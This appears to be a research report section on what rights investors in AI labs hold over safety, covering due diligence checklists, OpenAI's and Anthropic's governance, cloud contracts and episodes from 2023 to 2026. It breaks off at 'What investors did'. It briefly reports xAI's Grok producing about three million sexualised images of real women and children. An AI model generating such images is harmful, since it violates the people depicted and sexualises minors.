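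UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, covers technology in more depth. It begins with questions about whether the AI is real, because some start-ups have secretly used people to do the work. It advises investors to ask for a live demonstration on inputs that nobody at the company has seen. It also includes some of the questions that safety diligence would need: where the company stores its model weights and who can access them, what security incidents it has had, and whether carefully designed inputs could make the model produce dangerous outputs.

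The word "catastrophic" appears in the checklist once, in a warning about AI agents whose actions the company cannot undo. The checklist has no questions about whether a model could evade human control or help with biological weapons. That is reasonable for the start-ups it is meant for, most of which don't train powerful models. But an investor who used it on an AI lab would learn something about security and little about the worst things the lab's model could do.

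Investors also ask for contractual promises about AI, and a company that breaks one may have to compensate them. The US National Venture Capital Association added promises about generative AI to its model share purchase agreement, and Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) describes three of them. The company promises that it follows the licences and laws that apply to the AI tools it uses, that it will not enter confidential information into tools that train on it, and that it will not use AI in ways that would weaken its ownership of its intellectual property. All three cover the company's use of AI, so an investor would learn almost nothing about a lab from them.

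The equivalent British document is broader. According to Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), companies that use it promise that their AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm, and that they have policies for ethical use. Of these standard documents, it comes closest to safety diligence. However, a lab that publicly warns of catastrophic risk could hardly promise that its models pose no risk. The promise also protects the investor rather than the victims, since the investor is the one who could claim compensation if it proved false.

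### Voluntary frameworks and what investors do with them

Investors who want to look beyond legal and financial risk can use several voluntary frameworks for "responsible AI", a term that usually covers fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability. One is a playbook that the World Economic Forum wrote with an arm of CPP Investments, a Canadian pension investor. It lists nine kinds of risk, including bias, privacy violations, inaccurate output and misuse, and mentions that people may use AI for cyberattacks. It also suggests seven questions for pension funds and other asset owners to ask their fund managers, but a manager could answer all seven without discussing whether a model might help someone cause mass deaths.

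The playbook includes some evidence that investors are pushing companies toward responsible AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $1.5 trillion state fund, wrote to more than 60 company boards to encourage it. A coalition of investors pressed technology companies to adopt ethical AI policies, and 19 of the 200 companies in a 2023 benchmark later published their first AI principles. Members of the coalition had contacted all 19, but some might have published principles anyway, and companies can publish principles without following them.

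Responsible Innovation Labs, a group of technology founders and investors, published commitments for start-ups in November 2023. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors signed at the launch, including General Catalyst and Lux Capital. The commitments cover testing, transparency and forecasts of risks and benefits. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2024) suggested that signatories could improve safety across the industry by pushing other companies to regulate themselves in similar ways. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the group, appealed to self-interest, telling Fortune (2023) that start-ups need customers to trust their systems. This is a good argument for reliable products, but it doesn't cover harm that customers would never notice.

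The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international investor network, encourages its members to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. PRI staff describe client demand as one of the main reasons venture firms take up responsible investment. Pandian and Dunbar of PRI want limited partners, the investors in venture funds, to use the network's standard questionnaire for venture firms. They think this would ease limited partners' fear that asking about ESG issues could shut them out of a fund. That fear is probably greatest in a boom.

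The clearest example of a VC acting on safety is Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that invests only in AI. Morris and Rosenberg, in *Underwriting Responsible AI*, explain that its framework scores each threat by its likelihood and severity. Unlike a list of legal questions, such a framework can account for a disaster that is unlikely but enormous. Radical also uses its term sheets to ask companies to work with it on responsible AI guidelines. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that Radical has turned down some start-ups because of AI safety risks. This shows that safety diligence can change an investment decision, but it is one firm's account of its own conduct.

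Other VCs find such questions harder. Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 venture capital professionals with two partner organisations between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. Yet only 14% rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, and 27% thought they had enough expertise, while 74% felt confident about ESG in general. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) reports that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

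These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The organisers sent the survey to their own networks, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), so the people who answered were likely to be more interested in the subject than most VCs. The sample is also small, with 56 people, so 14% is eight of them. Reframe Venture offers training in responsible AI, which gives it some reason to emphasise the gap between belief and practice.

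The survey also did not measure safety diligence. Its organisers publish a due diligence tool with questions on data, reliance on suppliers, governance and compliance. The accompanying primer promises "no superintelligence talk", according to Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025). This may help win over sceptical investors, but it leaves out the risks an investor in an AI lab would most need to examine.

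Limited partners may be starting to ask venture firms more about AI. About half of the VCs surveyed expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund, and ImpactAlpha describes limited partners in the US asking direct questions about AI risk. Reframe Venture argued in late 2025 that limited partners could demand more of venture firms because those firms were finding it hard to raise money. So AI labs can have plenty of capital available while many of the firms that might fund them struggle to raise it.

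Calvello argues that even this pressure concerns the wrong risks. He says limited partners ask almost no fund managers whether their due diligence covered safety practices, and that the industry has frameworks for bias and privacy but almost none for the dangers of the most advanced models. He gives no count, but the published checklists fit his description. He wants asset owners to ask who outside a company can verify its safety controls, how quickly the fund would learn that a control had failed, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment. An investor could ask a lab these questions without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

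## What rights have investors in AI labs obtained?

Investors in AI labs have obtained large financial rights but little say over safety. The strongest known safety conditions at any lab came from two state attorneys general. Unlike most of the evidence so far, the contracts and filings in this section concern AI labs specifically, but the record is incomplete because most of the agreements are private and companies black out parts of the ones they publish.

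### OpenAI, from a donor's board seat to a for-profit company

The clearest case of a funder gaining power for the sake of safety involved a donor. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophes, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which had begun in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, including a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the research the grant would fund.

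Open Philanthropy was a donor and earned no return, so its seat on OpenAI's board could serve only that purpose. But the seat carried one vote among several, and Open Philanthropy had no veto over what OpenAI released. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff.

OpenAI needed far more money than donors were offering, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investments while the non-profit's board kept control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their profits, and OpenAI advised them in the paperwork to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI proposed these terms itself. The terms protected the mission by limiting investors' rights, but gave no investor a way to enforce it.

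Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return, it got a share of future profits and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and became its exclusive cloud provider. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), a limit that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its non-profit board would decide when the company had built it.

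As part of their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. No other investor is known to have had a formal part in a lab's release decisions. The board is hard to count as a check on OpenAI, however, because Microsoft also wanted to release the models. Microsoft later confirmed that it had run small tests of an early OpenAI model in Bing in India before the board had reviewed them.

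Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Microsoft then received an observer seat, which let it attend meetings but not vote, and gave it up in July 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. Material influence is the lowest level of control in UK merger law, and a company can gain it through contracts as well as votes.

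The next investors bargained over returns. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a $157 billion valuation, and investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a for-profit within two years. OpenAI also reportedly asked them not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a round of up to $40 billion and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

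Under these conditions, OpenAI could have lost up to $20 billion of funding if the restructuring talks had dragged on into 2026, whatever the reason for the delay. The investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits, and a for-profit company would be easier to list on a stock exchange. They were not asking OpenAI to take more risks with its models, but they made their funding conditional on rewriting the structure that included the non-profit's control, which was the main safeguard for OpenAI's mission.

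### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI could not restructure without satisfying the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. Their job includes making sure a charity's assets keep serving its purpose. OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

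OpenAI's restructuring, which took effect on October 28, 2025, removed the cap on investors' returns. It also made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

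Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
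- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

A standard protective provision does not give investors the power to halt a release. An investor could in principle negotiate such a veto, but no investor in OpenAI is known to have asked for one. The second condition also weakens investors' position, because a director can no longer defend a risky release by pointing to its value to shareholders.

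One weakness in the conditions is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was largely supervising decisions its own directors had made. The agreement required the foundation to have only two directors from outside the company's board within a year, and one of those was the committee's chair. Even so, the attorneys general can go back to court if OpenAI breaks its promises, and no investor holds a comparable right on safety.

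Microsoft renegotiated its own rights at the same time. Its licence now runs to 2032 and covers models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define in their announcement. An independent panel of experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. In effect, Microsoft gained access to the technology that the 2019 exclusion had kept from it. Most of the money that Amazon later promised OpenAI depended on a stock-market listing or a technological milestone. These conditions rewarded speed, and no published term of the deal mentioned safety.

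### Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic's first backers included people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had helped found two research organisations on catastrophic risk, led its first round of $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led a $580 million round. He spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he saw warning signs about Bankman-Fried, so he gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

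That caution proved wise, and it shows why a funder's stated concern for safety is a poor reason to give it power. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake to the highest suitable bidders. Any rights attached to the shares would have passed to the buyers, who might have used them for purposes other than safety.

Anthropic created a trust whose trustees would elect some of its directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company could already lawfully put safety ahead of profit, but nobody could make its directors do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal freedom did not seem enough, because directors were still accountable only to shareholders. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors.

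*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's original design. The trust has five voting trustees and, unlike most trusts, exists to pursue a purpose instead of benefiting particular people. It would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of some major decisions. Because of the milestones, raising more money could give the trust control of the board sooner, so in this one respect a funding boom would strengthen a safety check.

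Investors had to accept this loss of future control when they bought their shares, but none is known to have proposed it. One safety-minded funder, Open Philanthropy, had a seat on Anthropic's early board, held by Luke Muehlhauser. He left in 2024, and the trust chose the software executive Jay Kreps to succeed him.

By autumn 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them in early October. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors holding preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust could elect the other four, a majority, but Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not filled the seat. That left the board split three to three between the trust's directors and the rest, and the chief executive could break a tie.

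At Anthropic, Razavi's position came closest to the investor control described in earlier sections. Earlier versions of the company's charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions listed in a private agreement. The list could have covered safety, but such lists usually protect investors' money. The September 2026 charter dropped the rule, although loops thinks a private agreement probably still gave Razavi some powers.

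Amazon and Google invested much more in Anthropic but got less power. Neither had a seat on its board. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined both partnerships in 2024 and decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It did not rule on Amazon's influence because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small to give it jurisdiction.

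### What the cloud companies' contracts contain

The best evidence on the cloud companies' terms comes from contracts that outsiders normally don't see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the findings. It draws on documents up to September 2024, and it groups some findings together and redacts others to protect trade secrets.

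The cloud companies had a direct interest in their labs' success. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and all three cloud companies received some revenue from their partnerships. OpenAI could allocate up to $92 billion in profits to Microsoft, about seven times Microsoft's investment, according to press reports. Some of the companies also discussed buying their AI partner outright in internal documents, though others were less keen on the idea.

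The consultation rights were weaker than a vote but could still matter. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One gave it input on a subject that the staff redacted. The staff noted that companies used these rights to different degrees and that the rights varied in how much they could affect a lab's daily work. A cloud company that learned about a risky decision in advance could object privately, but the lab could ignore the objection.

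Exclusivity terms had a more direct effect on releases. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or give its own customers substantially better models than its partner sold. Such terms could conflict with caution. A lab that wanted to release a powerful model slowly, to a few customers on its own service where it could watch for misuse, might also have to offer it on its partner's cloud. FTC staff did not discuss this possibility.

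The labs also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Lab's reported cloud-spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

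FTC staff call this circular spending, because part of the investment returns to the investor as sales. Limited liability already caps what an investor can lose, and these sales reduce it further. One cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers to others or use them itself. Such an investor has less incentive to investigate the lab's dangers, although a disaster that led governments to restrict AI would hurt its cloud sales too.

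In return for money and computing power, the cloud companies also gained access to the labs' intellectual property, including model specifications and development methods. One described its partnership as a "bridge" towards learning how to build the most advanced models. This access would be very useful for safety diligence, since an investor who can see how a lab trains and tests a model knows far more than a VC with a checklist. But in the documents the staff quote, the companies value it for their own products.

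FTC staff describe rights to equity, revenue, consultation and exclusivity, as well as spending commitments, but no safety term. The only mention of safety in their account comes from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said after Microsoft gave up its observer seat that OpenAI would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This plan doesn't give Microsoft a right to block anything. A safety term could still exist in the redacted passages, and the staff had little reason to look for one because they were studying competition. The omission is therefore only moderate evidence that the contracts contained no such term.

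### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its stock-market listing, made many of its investors' rights public for the first time. The listing also changed those rights. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give the founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, also in The Information, reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. So the founders' side proposed this structure, and existing investors could have resisted it.

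The company now has five classes of share, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) summarises on its cover:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
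| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F consists of one share. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), together roughly a tenth of the company. If those shares had ten votes each, as super-voting shares often do, and every other share had one, the founders would cast about 53% of the votes. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with 2% of the company and about 17% of the votes.

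A single share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the general vote, however few ordinary shares they keep, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. It lapses when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Such a deadlock is one of the few ways outside investors could decide a general vote. Normally, according to the S-1, they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

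The founders' majority covers only part of the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four, one of whom needs additional approval. Holders of preferred shares elected their own director before the listing, but investors no longer do. Venture contracts usually end investors' special rights when a company goes public, but it is less usual that nobody who buys shares afterwards can gain comparable influence.

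After the listing, and before the underwriters bought extra shares, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, their stakes were worth about $420 billion, but neither company could vote on an ordinary resolution. Buyers in the private sale alongside the listing, including the chip supplier Broadcom, also received only Class N shares.

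#### Who can change or enforce the trust

The trust is the part of this structure that exists for safety. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, and Zinner reports that they must tell a committee of Anthropic's board in advance. The trust's share has no expiry date. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, though Fontaine and Stubbs know a lot about security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

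Outsiders knew little about the trust's own rules until the listing. Four days before Anthropic filed, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque. The rules matter because a trust is a weak check on anyone who can easily rewrite it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. According to loops, the pre-listing charter let shareholders convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones only if both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed.

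Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which would explain why employees have their own class of share with votes on only a few matters. On that reading, Anthropic's staff are best placed to defend the trust against the founders, and outside investors' consent is not enough to protect it. Employees may understand a model's dangers better than any shareholder, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. But many also own equity that a delayed release could make less valuable. They also lose their voting stock if they leave for a rival, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so a worried employee could not move to another lab and keep that vote.

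Outside investors can formally protect the trust's purpose only by going to court. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an investor or group that sues must have held at least 10% of the votes attached to certain shares for at least a year, and must stay above 10% throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

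That hurdle is very high. If only voting shares count, they are worth roughly $1 trillion at the offer price, so a 10% stake would cost about $100 billion. Even a buyer of every share in the public offering, which raised $93.5 billion, would probably fall short. Anyone who bought at the listing would also have to wait until November 2027. Large index funds might together reach 10%, but the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they would organise a lawsuit over safety.

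A high threshold also makes it harder for investors to harass the trustees. Enforcing the agreement means making the trust follow its own rules, so with a low threshold a hedge fund could sue trustees whose caution was costing it money. The high threshold blocks hostile and helpful investors alike, but investors have rarely pressed labs to be more careful, so protection from the hostile ones is probably worth more. However, if the founders, the company and the trustees all agreed to neglect the trust's purpose, almost nobody else could sue over it, though Sharma notes that shareholders may still have other legal remedies.

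Investors have no direct role in release decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The company needs approval from both the board and the trust only when its case rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the risk. Sharma asks how the company would settle a disagreement between these bodies and whether the safeguards would survive the cost of a delay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement.

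#### The rights that suppliers kept

Amazon, Google and Broadcom have contractual rights that their shares do not carry. Rijo reviewed the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 and found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's money also depended on milestones. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of loan, as payment for renting out chips. The notes carry 9% interest normally and 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", a difference of $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes.

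Funding that depends on revenue could discourage caution. If Anthropic held back a model for three months of extra testing and missed a revenue target as a result, it might have to wait for funding just when its income was lower. Outsiders cannot tell how likely that is because Anthropic redacted the targets. The pressure was also weaker after the listing, because Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which cut the conditional financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

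These terms reward Anthropic for selling more and taking delivery of chips. An investor who can make $10 billion conditional on revenue could also make it conditional on passing a security audit or publishing a safety test. Google and Amazon had the money and technical staff to negotiate such a condition, but none appears in the published accounts of the contracts.

### Newer labs

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, gave its investors less control from the outset. It raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to press reports, Murati's vote on the board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined by one. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, and the team has let Murati cast those votes.

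Founders with 100 votes per share keep a voting majority until they own less than about 1% of the company, compared with about 9% for the ten-vote shares that Goodwin describes as typical. Murati obtained these terms in the lab's first round, before it had released a product. They would let her delay a release or go ahead with one even if every investor and director objected.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two others, said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It said its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors still supplied $1 billion that September and $2 billion in April 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. They accepted an indefinite wait for revenue, which removes one reason to release a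 model early. But the founders proposed this arrangement, and no published term lets investors check whether the lab's work is safe or decide what "safe" means.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, went in the opposite direction. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good. It gave up that status in May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round, and this became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. Investors who wanted the duty kept could have made it a condition of the round. Nothing public shows whether any of them asked, or even whether they all knew. SpaceX, where Musk has long held most of the votes, took over xAI in February 2026.

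### Early and late rounds

The funders most interested in safety came early and contributed the least money. Open Philanthropy's $30 million bought a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic when it was worth well under $1 billion. Later investors put in much more, and their known contracts cover revenue, chips, cloud spending and corporate structure. This pattern is consistent with booms crowding out safety terms, but also with the technology becoming valuable enough to attract ordinary investors.

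Some details fit the boom explanation badly. OpenAI's investors got better financial terms as the boom grew, because the company needed sums that only a few investors could provide. They accepted a cap on their returns in 2019 and got it removed in 2025. They had bargaining power in a market that was supposed to favour founders, and they used it to improve their returns. Anthropic's investors accepted the trust in 2023, when overall venture funding had slumped, although interest in AI was already growing fast. So this unusual limit on investors' control did not depend on a market-wide boom.

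Competition law may also explain why the later investors lack votes. A cloud company that took voting shares and a board seat in a leading lab would invite regulators to treat the deal as a merger. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were examining the partnership. Amazon and Google might have preferred non-voting shares for the same reason, even if Anthropic had offered them voting shares. They might also have valued their contracts and control of computing power more than votes.

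Founders' demands for control may also stem partly from the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. Murati was the company's chief technology officer at the time, and Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. Anyone who lived through that might want firm control of their next company in any market. Extra votes for founders have also spread far beyond AI. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

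Five labs are too few to separate these explanations, and the cases are not independent. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. Events at OpenAI shaped each lab's terms in part. No lab has published the full terms of both a round raised in a quiet market and one raised in a hot market, so nobody can yet compare what the same founders conceded under each condition.

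## What have investors done when a lab's safety position threatened its value?

Investors in AI labs have mostly tried to protect the value of their stakes when a safety question threatened it. In two of six episodes between 2023 and 2026, they pressed a lab's leaders, and they got what they wanted once. In a third, an investor's warning to the government helped shut down a lab's newest models. Many of these accounts come from unnamed people talking to reporters, and outsiders rarely learn about private pressure.

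### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Microsoft had invested billions and built its AI products on OpenAI's models.

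None of these investors had a vote on the board, so over the weekend Microsoft, Thrive and others urged the directors to bring Altman back, and some investors asked lawyers whether they could sue. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

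Safety was part of the dispute but probably not the immediate cause of Altman's dismissal. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

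Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors had also reportedly learned of Microsoft's unreviewed test in India from an employee rather than from Altman. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

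Investors would probably have wanted Altman back whatever the reason for his dismissal, so their campaign is weak evidence that they opposed safety measures. It is stronger evidence that the board had less power than intended. OpenAI had designed the board to be able to overrule investors, but the directors gave in less than a week after the staff took the investors' side. The employees had their own motives, including loyalty to Altman and the shares they were about to sell. The directors also weakened their case by explaining almost nothing about their decision. If they had published evidence that Altman had misled them about safety, investors would have faced a harder choice.

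### xAI and the Grok images, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children to make them look undressed or nearly so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

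On January 6 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Nvidia and Cisco. The announcement covered computing power and future products but did not mention the images. None of these investors appears to have commented publicly on the images.

Most of the investors had probably committed before the images spread, since a round of that size takes weeks or months to negotiate and the press had reported on a large xAI round in November. But Tesla, which Musk also runs, knew about the scandal when it agreed on January 16 to put about $2 billion into the same round. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations.

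Tesla and SpaceX are hardly independent investors, though. SpaceX bought xAI in February at a reported valuation of $250 billion, slightly more than the $230 billion that investors had reportedly accepted a month earlier.

xAI did tighten Grok's rules. It restricted image generation on X to paying users on January 9, and on January 14 X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Both changes followed threats from governments, and no published account credits an investor with either of them. The harm fell mainly on the people in the pictures, which gave investors little financial reason to step in before regulators did.

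### Anthropic's commitment to pause, February 2026

Starting in 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation.

No public document or interview shows that an investor asked Anthropic to change its promise to stop, though anyone who has paid for fast growth has an obvious reason to dislike such a promise. The timing is slight evidence against investor pressure, since Anthropic announced the funding on February 12 and investors had agreed on a price while the old promise still stood. They may have known the change was coming, and Anthropic may also have had later investors in mind, because many people expected it to go public soon. Outsiders can't check either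 possibility.

Anthropic's own explanation was that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe. Fear of falling behind can weaken a safety promise without any investor mentioning it, but investors contributed to that fear by funding rivals too. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, both backed Anthropic and then supplied much of OpenAI's record round a month later.

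Nothing public suggests that anyone who bought shares in February made keeping the old commitment a condition of investing, and no large investor seems to have objected when the lab dropped it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, February and March 2026

Two days after changing its pause policy, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits, and this time several investors did act.

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and its model Claude was the first the military brought into its classified networks. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the Pentagon wanted four leading labs to allow "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official replied that both categories had large grey areas and that the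 military could not negotiate every use with a supplier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that emails a court later released confirm that the two sides fought over these limits, not access to the model.

On February 26, the day before a deadline, Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk" and said this would stop government contractors from using Claude in any part of their business. OpenAI announced its own classified deal the same day and said it had kept the same two limits as Anthropic.

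#### What was at stake

The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the label was a much bigger threat. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported annualized revenue of about $19 billion, with around 80%, or $15 billion, coming from business customers.

At $380 billion, investors were paying about $20 for each dollar of annual revenue. At that ratio, losing the $200 million contract would take about $4 billion off the company's value. If the company lost a tenth of its revenue from business customers because of the label, its value would fall by about $30 billion, or 8%. The actual loss could have been much larger or smaller, since nobody knew how widely the government would apply the label.

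#### What investors did

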